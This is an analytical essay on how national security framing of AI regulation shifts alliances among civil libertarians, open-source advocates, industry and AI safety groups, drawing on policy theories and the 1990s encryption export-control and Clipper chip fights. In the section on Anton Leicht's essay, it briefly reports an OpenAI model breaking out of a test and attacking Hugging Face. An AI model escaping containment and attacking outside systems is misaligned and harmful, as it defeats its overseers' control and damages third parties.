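# How national security framing reshapes political coalitions around AI regulation

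## The national security framing of AI and the four camps it touches

National security framing means presenting rules for artificial intelligence mainly as a matter of defending the country against foreign rivals, attackers or dangerous technology. It has become one of the main ways Americans on every side argue about AI regulation. Since late 2025, officials in Washington have invoked national security to attack state AI laws, to justify government testing of new models, to cut foreigners off from two advanced models, and to demand that a company drop its limits on military use. Each move pleased some groups and alarmed others, and the divisions did not always match those in earlier fights over AI rules.

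A frame presents an issue by emphasizing some features over others, which suggests what the problem is and what remedy fits it. An AI system that sorts job applications can be described as a discrimination problem, a gain in productivity, or a field in which China must not get ahead, and a listener who accepts one of these descriptions is already closer to supporting a particular policy. Lobbyists know this. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, whose clients include Google, remarked during a busy week of AI events in Washington on "how differently the same technology is being framed depending on the room", in a story carried by ArcaMax. A warning can be accurate and still be a frame. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper by Berkeley researchers, takes roughly this position, treating national security claims as "contested political arguments rather than neutral descriptions of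 harm".

### Three versions that lead to opposite policies

People who use the competition version of this framing argue that regulation would make the country lose its lead over China, and they usually want fewer rules. President Trump based Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on this claim, writing that "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the department judged onerous.

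In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows firms down substantially, and that the extra speed does more for security than the oversight a country gives up. He disputes all three. He challenges the first by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which by his figures shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Supporters of the race can answer that winning depends on more than model performance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicted that the country with the most firms, users and suppliers around its AI would set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits" (quoted by ArcaMax). A country could have more users and suppliers even if its models were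 no better than its rival's. Abiri does not reject security as the yardstick. He argues that deregulation harms security by putting dangerous tools in adversaries' hands, so he defends regulation in the same terms his opponents use to attack it.

The dangerous-capability version focuses on the models more than the rival. People who use it say that advanced models can be used as weapons or stolen, and they usually ask for testing, secrecy or export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. For example, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, discusses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It argues that governments need at least an "independent capacity to evaluate the dangers before such models are deployed".

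The military-need version is the claim that the state must have access to AI firms' products, and authority over their use, for defence. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth put it bluntly in February 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in a post that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*).

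Suppose a company has built a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under the competition version of the national security framing, the company should release it immediately without asking permission. Under the dangerous-capability version, it should withhold the model until the government has tested it, and perhaps keep it from foreigners afterward. Under the military-need version, the release date hardly matters, but the company may not attach conditions when the armed forces want the model. No policy satisfies all three versions, since testing delays release and punishing a leading domestic laboratory over contract terms weakens the country's ability to compete. Yet the Trump administration acted on all three within about six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* presents them as competing answers to the unresolved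 question of whether to race ahead, assert control of AI for military advantage, or reduce the worst risks now.

### What counts as a coalition

A coalition is a set of groups that act together on a policy, whether or not they share reasons. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, by the consultancy Penta, gives two examples. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, and Senator Josh Hawley, a populist Republican, signed a letter demanding that data centres disclose their energy use. In the same month, a House committee passed an AI security bill 29–0. Warren and Hawley agree on disclosure but on little about what should follow from it. Penta calls such alliances "coalitions of convenience" and considers them likely to fracture.

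The best evidence of an alliance is something that required a decision from its members, such as a joint letter, a shared court brief, a recorded vote or money paid into a common fund. Separate press releases from two organisations denouncing the same order are much weaker evidence. A participant's own description falls somewhere in between. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI tools for children, told The Daily Signal that pro-family conservatives had allied with populists and with the national security wing of the right. He was well placed to know, but he also had a stake in the matter.

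Splits leave similar traces, such as former co-signers on opposite sides, a usual ally declining to sign, or a legislator voting against the bloc. But a defection alone does not reveal its cause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Its researchers attribute the change to a shift in political power towards deregulation. Security arguments may have contributed to the change, or may only have been used to justify it. Showing that the framing moved a group requires evidence of the group's position before and after, and some reason to think that party, money or commercial interest did not cause the change.

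### The four camps

Civil libertarians defend speech, privacy and due process against the state. Their best-known organisations are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They do not oppose regulation as such. ACLU experts interviewed by Quezada and Mimbela (2026) want strict anti-discrimination standards, and disclosure when a machine helps decide on a loan, job or benefit. EPIC's director called Trump's December 2025 order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now" (EPIC, *The Record*, 2025).

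The civil liberties camp most fears a state that secretly uses AI to watch people. In his *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), EFF's policy analyst told a House subcommittee that a language model could infer that someone attends a particular mosque from their website visits, social media activity and phone location during services. He asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. EFF also holds that software is speech, so it is suspicious of any rule about who may publish or use a model. The camp does not fully agree on that point. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised the possibility that Congress might create an independent authority to test and even license advanced models, which is probably much further than EFF would go.

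Open-source advocates want AI models to be free for anyone to download, study and modify. They include Hugging Face, which hosts a very large public library of models; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. They most fear a rule that treats posting a model's weights as an export or as a release needing approval. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check its customers, withdraw the product or block a country. Someone who has published the weights can do none of this, so a licence condition requiring such controls would inconvenience the company but prohibit open release. Both the competition and the dangerous-capability versions of the national security framing affect this camp, because open American models can spread American technology abroad but can also reach anyone the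 government wants to keep away from it.

Industry is the least unified of the four. Closed-model labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their weights private and sell access, so they can bear a good deal of testing and secrecy that would ruin an open-weight developer such as France's Mistral. These labs also disagree with each other. OpenAI warned the White House in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri records, while Anthropic has said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD sell hardware around the world, so export controls on chips cost them revenue, whatever they think of rules for models. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and host other companies' models, so they supply labs that they sometimes also compete with.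 Smaller businesses worry about mandates. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for app developers, hoped that the government's new review process would stay voluntary. Much of the industry's political money has gone toward getting federal rules that block state ones. The super PAC Leading the Future, with $100 million to spend, backs candidates who want such rules, and Punchbowl News reports that the industry defends this by pointing to the race with China.

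AI safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety and Public First Action want binding rules against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They fear that companies and governments will build uncontrollable systems because each is afraid of being second, so the competition version is the argument they most need to defeat. But the dangerous-capability version helps them reach people who have no interest in loss of control. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Public First Action's candidate questionnaire covers national security risks, child protection and jobs. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* quotes the group's ally Brad Carson, a former congressman, listing risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity." Anthropic supports that effort, which places the company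 in two camps.

People who fear an AI catastrophe were close to security thinking before the current fights, and this has long irritated other critics of AI. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) described a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who stress surveillance, bias and working conditions. It observed that many doomers were closer to libertarians in the technology world or to Washington's security hawks, while the ethicists' concerns echoed those of the left. AI Now's researchers, who are on the ethicists' side, complain that government interest in catastrophic risk ended up tying officials more closely to the companies.

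### How security language entered US policy

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which joined safety and security to workers' rights, civil rights and the reduction of bias, as The Blaze, a conservative outlet, recalls.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issued a national security memorandum on drawing private firms' AI expertise into defence and intelligence work.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.
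- **11 February 2025:** Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".
- **3 June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **July 2025:** The White House published its AI Action Plan, which presents victory in the race as imperative.
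- **11 December 2025:** Trump signed the order against state AI laws.
- **27 February 2026:** Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can bar military contractors from working with a firm, after it refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as PBS News reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).
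- **April 2026:** Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos, a model able to find security flaws in software.
- **May 2026:** Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that models might need a review like the one for new drugs, a turn that Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, describes as a "sea change".
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models, and which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
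- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking, and so barred foreigners from its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).
- **30 June 2026:** The department lifted those controls, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
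- **August 2026:** The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The renaming of the AI Safety Institute shows how hard it can be to tell which version of the framing has won. Biden's administration had set up the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test advanced models. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick presented the change as a defeat for security arguments, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the duties he gave the new centre largely concern security. Its staff were to test models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements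 with developers, look for back doors in adversaries' systems, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The list does not include discrimination, privacy or loss of human control.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's press notice, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard a month later, thought the new name marked a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The centre's list of duties partly supports both views. Testing for weapons-related dangers survived, which gave a safety group reason to be relieved, but the public accountability that civil libertarians and ethicists would have cared about seems to have been lost. A year later, Trump's June order took the most sensitive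 decision away from the centre. The director of the National Security Agency now uses a classified process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

Security language in a single document could therefore help safety groups while hurting their possible allies, and the same could happen with a bill, a lawsuit or an export rule. The evidence needs to show whether national security framing brings new allies to AI regulation, drives existing ones away, or rearranges the camps so that groups allied on one measure oppose each other on the next.

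## What theories of policy-making predict

Theories of how alliances change when people redefine an issue lead to different expectations about AI. If the theory of securitization is right, officials who call AI a security matter will take decisions away from most other participants. Research on venue change suggests instead that new groups will push their way in. The Advocacy Coalition Framework suggests that old alliances will outlast the new vocabulary, and the economist Bruce Yandle's work points to the companies that profit. Each theory is useful here only if some pattern of letters, votes or lawsuits would count against it.

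### Security as a claim to special powers

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver warned that "power holders can always try to use the instrument" to gain control of an issue. He also doubted that campaigners gain by applying the word to causes such as the environment, because it evokes threat and defence and gives the state the leading role. AI safety groups that adopt security language run the same risk of giving the state the leading role.

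In a 1998 book, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde wrote that an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* records later complaints, chiefly that the book left unclear who the audience was and how anyone could tell that it had agreed. Paul Roe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the review discusses, shows why it matters who the audience is. Tony Blair never persuaded the British public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which gave him the consent he needed to act. For AI the audience can be smaller still. The Commerce Department imposed its June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic without public rulemaking.

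*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to very advanced AI and predicts that security claims will succeed in some fields and fail in others, partly because abstract warnings clash with what professionals see in their own work. For example, a hospital manager who uses AI to schedule nurses will probably not regard the software as a matter of national survival.

Security words in official documents are weak evidence that anyone has accepted such a claim. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms appear close together in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". In the American texts, "safety" was associated with "robustness" and "reliability", and the best-connected terms included risk, rights and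 privacy, all of which are ordinary risk-management vocabulary. The American texts include Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since rescinded, so the map is more useful as a baseline for later documents than as a description of current policy.

Securitization theory predicts that when officials win acceptance for a security claim, decisions pass to a few people with unusual powers. Groups that work through hearings, public comments and lawsuits should then lose influence, whichever side they were on, and share a grievance even if they still disagree about AI rules. Security claims followed by ordinary bills, open rulemaking and unchanged alliances would count against the theory. Some researchers infer from a policy change that an audience has accepted the threat, but they cannot then use that acceptance to explain the change. Testing the theory requires separate evidence of acceptance,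 such as votes, polls or statements.

### A new image and a new venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why American policy barely changes for years and then changes abruptly. Most of the time, a small circle of officials, firms and experts, known as a policy subsystem, quietly manages an issue that has a flattering public image. When the image changes, outsiders take an interest and other institutions claim the right to decide. Their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), used nuclear power as the example. In 1955 Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. Baumgartner and Jones called the most dramatic version of this process subsystem collapse, in which changes "enable interests not generally supportive of the involved industry to intrude" (quoted in Hudson,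 *Subsystem collapse*).

A venue is the institution where a policy is decided, and a group that loses in one venue has a reason to redefine the issue so that another takes it up. The National Security Agency's new role under Executive Order 14409 is a change of venue. If venue changes drive coalitions, new alliances should form after them and favour groups that already have standing in the new venue. A laboratory with security-cleared staff would gain, while a consumer group that knows the Federal Trade Commission well would lose. It would be evidence against this explanation if alliances shifted while the venue stayed the same, or if the same groups kept winning after the venue changed.

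Nuclear power also shows how this theory differs from securitization. A frightening image of nuclear power let the industry's critics into policy-making, whereas intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret and can keep critics out. Counting participants is therefore a fair test between the two theories, if the count covers the places where the important decisions are made. Congress and the press may discuss AI more while those decisions move to classified meetings.

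### Old beliefs

The political scientist Paul Sabatier, who developed the Advocacy Coalition Framework from the late 1980s, thought that shared beliefs hold alliances together. Legislators, officials, researchers and campaigners who work on an issue for years form coalitions with others who share their convictions about what the problem is and how far government should go in solving it. They will compromise on details such as a reporting deadline but seldom give up these convictions, so allies and opponents tend to stay the same for a decade or so.

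On this view, the security framing should change the arguments groups make in their letters far more than who signs with them. EFF, which holds that software is speech, should oppose a licence for publishing models whether officials justify it by terrorism, China or consumer safety. If long-established organisations left their usual allies on one measure after another soon after the framing changed, that would be strong evidence against the framework.

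Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) point out in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that coalitions around a new issue are still forming, and that some participants have not yet worked out what they want. A defender of the framework could therefore explain almost any result by calling AI a new issue. A stricter test compares old organisations with young ones. If the framework is right, the ACLU and EFF should hold their positions, while groups founded to work on AI may still change allies.

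### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 Yandle drew a lesson from laws that banned Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling illegal liquor while the legal shops were closed. The two groups did not have to meet for the bootleggers to benefit from the respectable reason the Baptists gave politicians to vote for the bans.

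In Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, one group supports a rule on principle while another profits from it. A national security argument can supply the principle. Suppose a safety group asks Congress to require developers to control who uses their most capable models, because terrorists might use them. Closed-model labs could comply but open-weight developers could not, so the labs would profit from a rule that the safety group wants for unselfish reasons. Opposition to export controls could similarly unite chipmakers, who want the revenue, with open-source advocates, who want technology to spread across borders. The theory thus predicts that a firm's position will depend on what each rule would cost it and its rivals, whatever its executives say about China. It also predicts that some alliances will produce no joint letter, so lobbying records are a better place to look for them.

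The theory that firms' positions on regulation follow their commercial interests would be refuted if firms repeatedly supported rules that cost them more than their competitors. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use, at the risk of losing defence business, may not be such a case, because a reputation for restraint may also help sell products. But if "interest" includes reputation, hardly any behaviour could disprove the theory. The prediction can be tested only by working out a firm's commercial interest before learning its position.

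A law that Idaho passed in 2019 fits the pattern Yandle described, in which a business protecting its market and a group with a public-interest argument support the same rule, though Jacobson and colleagues do not use his terms. The law opened to public inspection the documents behind software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, with no exception for trade secrets. The American Bail Coalition, the trade group for insurers who back bail bonds and lose business when courts release people without bail, helped draft the bill. Its director testified that transparency was the "most important piece". An ACLU representative told legislators about a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid decisions, which won the attention of some who had been against the bill. The state's criminal defence lawyers opposed it, arguing that the existing bail system was the real injustice.

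### Why early AI laws won both parties

The Idaho law passed unanimously in a Republican-dominated legislature. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff ask why early state AI laws could attract such votes and why that later became harder. They identify four possible triggers of party conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

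Part of their evidence is a survey sent to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, against 54 per cent of all state legislators. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, only wide gaps between the parties mean much. The legislators who answered may also care more about AI than their colleagues do.

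Subject to those limits, the answers show that Democrats and Republicans agreed about the problem but disagreed about government's role. Some 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference by party, and 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and most Republicans wanted lighter oversight. The parties also disagreed sharply about security uses of AI. Some 65 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans judged that the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, and 51 and 18 per cent judged the same of police use, but the parties hardly differed on driverless cars.

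The researchers then traced four episodes of lawmaking. In Idaho, the sponsors first wanted to require proof that the risk tools were free of racial bias. Opponents denied that the tools were biased, and the sponsors dropped that requirement but kept the transparency rules, which few people objected to. The choice of policy tool mattered more in Illinois. A 2019 law required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed easily with votes from both parties. Two years later, an amendment asked some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small bloc of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provision.

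Colorado provides the cleanest comparison because it considered two AI bills a year apart. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, a bill paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, the police chiefs' association favoured a pause, and only the Security Industry Association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI opposed it. Republicans divided on the bill, even though it was a strict rule, unlike the notice and consent requirements of the Illinois law. The two bills differed in too many ways to tell which trigger produced the different coalitions.

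The facial recognition bill benefited from covering schools as well as the police, because legislators were not simply repeating their arguments about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, which means choosing the existing policy area to attach a new issue to. Venue shopping means choosing the institution that decides. A campaigner might present a bill as a schools measure instead of a policing one while keeping it in the same committee.

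These openings narrowed because people tied AI to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, developers learned to lobby in a more coordinated way, and legislators who had agreed on notices began to argue about stronger requirements. Some of the early agreement was also shallow, since Republicans could accept a notice rule as tacit approval of the technology and Democrats could accept it as a first step toward tougher rules.

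All four cases are laws that passed before the end of 2022, and none rested on national security. Applying the findings to security arguments is an inference, but a fairly natural one. The dangerous-capability version of the framing describes a new problem and gives scientists a prominent role, and its advocates often call only for testing. It should therefore attract both parties at first and lose Republicans when testing turns into licensing. The military-need version concerns the question on which legislators were furthest apart. A binding licensing law that drew equal support from both parties would be some evidence against this account.

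### The race as a reason against rules

Abiri offers a more pessimistic explanation of why rules fail. Once officials equate leadership in AI with national survival, he argues, a question with several reasonable answers becomes a test of patriotism. A legislator who wants a modest disclosure requirement has to answer the charge of helping Beijing. Companies have an incentive to encourage this, and did so in their submissions to the White House's AI Action Plan. Abiri also blames a common tendency to see contests as more zero-sum than they are. He finds a milder form of the same reasoning in China, where regulators dropped a proposed blanket licence from the 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

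The three assumptions behind the argument are not equally weak. Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead lasts, pointing out that Chinese models nearly caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. This is good evidence that rivals can catch up in quality, but weaker evidence that they can catch up in quantity. A country with ten times the computing power can run many more copies of an equally good model, and a hawk could reasonably call that a lasting lead. Abiri concedes that even a year's advantage might justify the sacrifice if it delivered something decisive.

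His argument that rules barely slow firms down is weaker. He cites a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut authorisation time by 40 per cent, and the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both examples compare faster regulation with slower regulation, so neither shows that firms move as fast with rules as without them. He also reports, as evidence that China regulates too, that the search company Baidu held back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed a security assessment, which is the kind of delay American companies complain about.

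The last assumption, that speed brings more security than oversight does, depends on what rules can prevent. If models spread within months whatever one government does, domestic rules cannot keep them from adversaries either, and Abiri's argument is incomplete without international limits. But he also says the race makes governments unwilling to accept such limits.

Who is right in this debate hardly matters for coalition politics, since legislators can act on a false assumption as readily as on a true one. If the race works as Abiri describes, industry should unite behind it, and officials who believe in it should avoid controlling domestic firms. The Trump administration's actions already cast doubt on the second prediction. It professes belief in the race as firmly as anyone, yet it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

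### The state takes over

Anton Leicht's essay *Locked Down* (August 2026) starts from that kind of intervention and predicts much more of it, even without a master plan. Leicht expects officials to ask to be consulted and laboratories to agree because they fear something worse. Officials then overreach, critics object, and the government retreats part of the way but keeps some of the new control. The next incident starts the process again. David Sacks, the technology investor who advised Trump on AI, fought the first draft of Executive Order 14409 but, according to Leicht, won only a short delay and a shorter review period. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. Leicht also thinks AI is easier to control than encryption was, because it depends on huge data centres and government goodwill.

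Leicht sees in this the beginnings of an alliance between safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI developed and spread as fast as possible. Accelerationists fear that security agencies will hold back useful technology. In his view, safety advocates should fear that the same agencies will put short-term political goals ahead of caution and shut out independent experts. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two outside research organisations, Redwood Research and METR, took on the investigation, and he suspects that safety advocates would feel much worse about an overconfident intelligence agency doing it.

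But Leicht does not expect the alliance to form by itself, because he expects each new restriction to address a real danger and safety advocates to be grateful that somebody is acting. Anthropic is a further complication, since it is the leading developer, is comfortable with security institutions, and is widely disliked by the accelerationists who would otherwise defend a private company against the state. Leicht's argument is about incentives, and he offers no record of joint action. A shared brief or letter from safety groups and accelerationists against secret review would support his argument, but safety groups defending such review while accelerationists attacked it would not.

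Abiri expects fewer rules, while Leicht expects more control. The June 2026 events favour Leicht, but both could be right, because a government can refuse to pass public laws that bind every company while its officials control particular companies by letter, telephone call and classified review. Civil libertarians and many firms would then have reason to ask for legislation they once opposed.

The table below applies each line of reasoning to the four camps. Several entries extend a theory to groups that its originators never discussed.

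| Explanation | Civil libertarians | Open-source advocates | Industry | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Lose influence and protest against secrecy | Join protests about procedure | Bargains privately with officials | Gain attention, then lose public oversight |
| Venue change | Lose in intelligence agencies and turn to the courts | Look for a friendlier agency | Firms with defence ties gain | Gain where agencies need their expertise |
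| Advocacy coalitions | Oppose state control whatever the stated reason | Keep fighting limits on publication | Established trade groups keep their positions | Newer groups may change partners |
| Baptists and bootleggers | Lend principles to firms that controls hurt | Side with chipmakers and open-weight developers | Splits according to who pays for each rule | Make the moral case for rules that favour closed labs |
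| Partisan triggers | Win both parties on transparency, divide them on weapons | Find Republican help against strict rules | Lobbies in a more coordinated way as party lines harden | Win both parties for testing, lose Republicans on licensing |
| Race as a reason against rules | See rights arguments lose to fear of China | Gain as exporters of American technology | Unites against regulation | Must argue that rules make the country safer |
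| Growing state control | Object, but lose one crisis at a time | Lose unless they can answer security fears | Complains, then complies | Share accelerationists' distrust of central power but may applaud each step |

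## The encryption export-control fights of the 1990s

The American government lost a similar fight in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Civil libertarians, cryptographers and software companies fought the restrictions until the government gave up most of them. The episode is a useful test of the theories because officials made a security claim, an alliance formed against them, and the outcome is known.

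### Why software needed an arms licence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its users were mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. In 1954 the government put it on the United States Munitions List, so exporting it required a State Department licence. That made sense while armies were the main buyers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a method that lets two people who have never met exchange secrets, and during the 1980s companies with networked computers began to want it.

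Officials limited the strength of exported encryption mainly by restricting key length. In 1994 the State Department usually refused a licence for keys longer than 40 bits, although it was more lenient with software for financial data. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find. EFF complained in 1997 that the government had set the limit at what the NSA could crack, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston's *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015).

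Export controls also affected Americans who never exported anything. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made versions of their products with weaker encryption for foreigners, but many firms could not afford two versions and sold everyone the weaker one. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, described export controls as a pillar of national cryptography policy and a growing source of controversy, because the state's need to eavesdrop conflicted with the needs of legitimate businesses.

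Export controls produced some absurd results. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing the computer code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classed the disk as a defence article. Posting software on the internet also counted as exporting it. In 1993 customs officers began investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), because copies had spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

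### How the Clipper chip's key escrow worked

Export controls could slow the spread of encryption overseas, but they did not help police tap encrypted calls within the United States. In a classified 1992 report quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI warned that unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The FBI wanted to prohibit any encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. The Clinton administration chose a less restrictive approach. On 16 April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that would give callers strong encryption and the government a way to obtain the keys. The NSA had developed the idea over about five years to meet the needs of law enforcement, according to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994).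 NIST, the Commerce Department agency that sets federal technical standards, was to formalize the scheme.

Holding a key in reserve with a third party is called key escrow. A call and a wiretap would have gone like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifying number and a permanent 80-bit key. Two agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department, each store one of the two components needed to rebuild that key.
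2. When two people start a call, their phones agree on a temporary session key. The chips scramble the conversation with it, using Skipjack, a classified algorithm from the NSA.
3. The chip also transmits a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contains the session key, locked with the chip's permanent key, together with the chip's identifying number and a checksum for detecting tampering. A "family key" that many chips share locks the whole block.
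4. Police who tap the line open the block with the family key and read the chip's number. They still cannot hear the call.
5. They show the two agencies their legal authority for the wiretap and receive the two components. With these they rebuild the permanent key, unlock the session key and decrypt the conversation.

People had to trust parts of the design that they could not check. Because each phone's key was permanent, an official who got it for one call could in principle decrypt every other call made on that phone. Officials kept the Skipjack algorithm secret because anyone who knew it could have built a phone with the same strong encryption but no escrow. A panel under Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, examined the algorithm and found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut, but other cryptographers could not verify that finding. Use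 of the chip was voluntary, though the government planned to buy so many devices that the market might follow.

The escrow system also had a flaw, which Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out in mid-1994. A receiving chip checked the access field only by its 16-bit checksum, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have a computer generate random blocks until one passed, then use the NSA's strong encryption with a block that police could not use to decrypt the messages.

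### Who commented on the standard

NIST published the escrow proposal in July 1993 and asked for comments by the end of September. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of computer scientists, asked the agency to accept comments by email, but NIST refused (CPSR, *NIST Comment Deadline*, 1993). EFF instead collected comments by email, printed them and had them delivered on paper with its own comment (1993), which was in "strong opposition" to the standard.

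NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard. Kehl and her colleagues count only two favourable comments among all 320. Even among the government agencies, seven complained that details of the escrow system were missing, and one declined to support the standard because it might have to replace its equipment.

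The objections that NIST counted show what companies and individuals had in common and where they differed.

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials had not announced how the escrow system would work | 19 (86%) | 213 (77%) |
| The algorithm was secret | 15 (68%) | 193 (70%) |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 (45%) | 199 (72%) |
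| The standard was premature while wider encryption policy was unsettled | 8 (36%) | 181 (66%) |
| American firms would lose ground in foreign markets | 8 (36%) | 28 (10%) |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 (23%) | 200 (72%) |

Companies and individuals complained almost equally about secrecy. Individuals cared far more about rights and a future ban, and companies cared more about foreign sales, but their shared complaint about procedure was enough to unite them. The second column does not represent 276 separate opinions, because EFF forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, and more than 80 per cent of the 298 repeated points EFF had made. The comments are better evidence of EFF's ability to mobilise people online than of what Americans thought.

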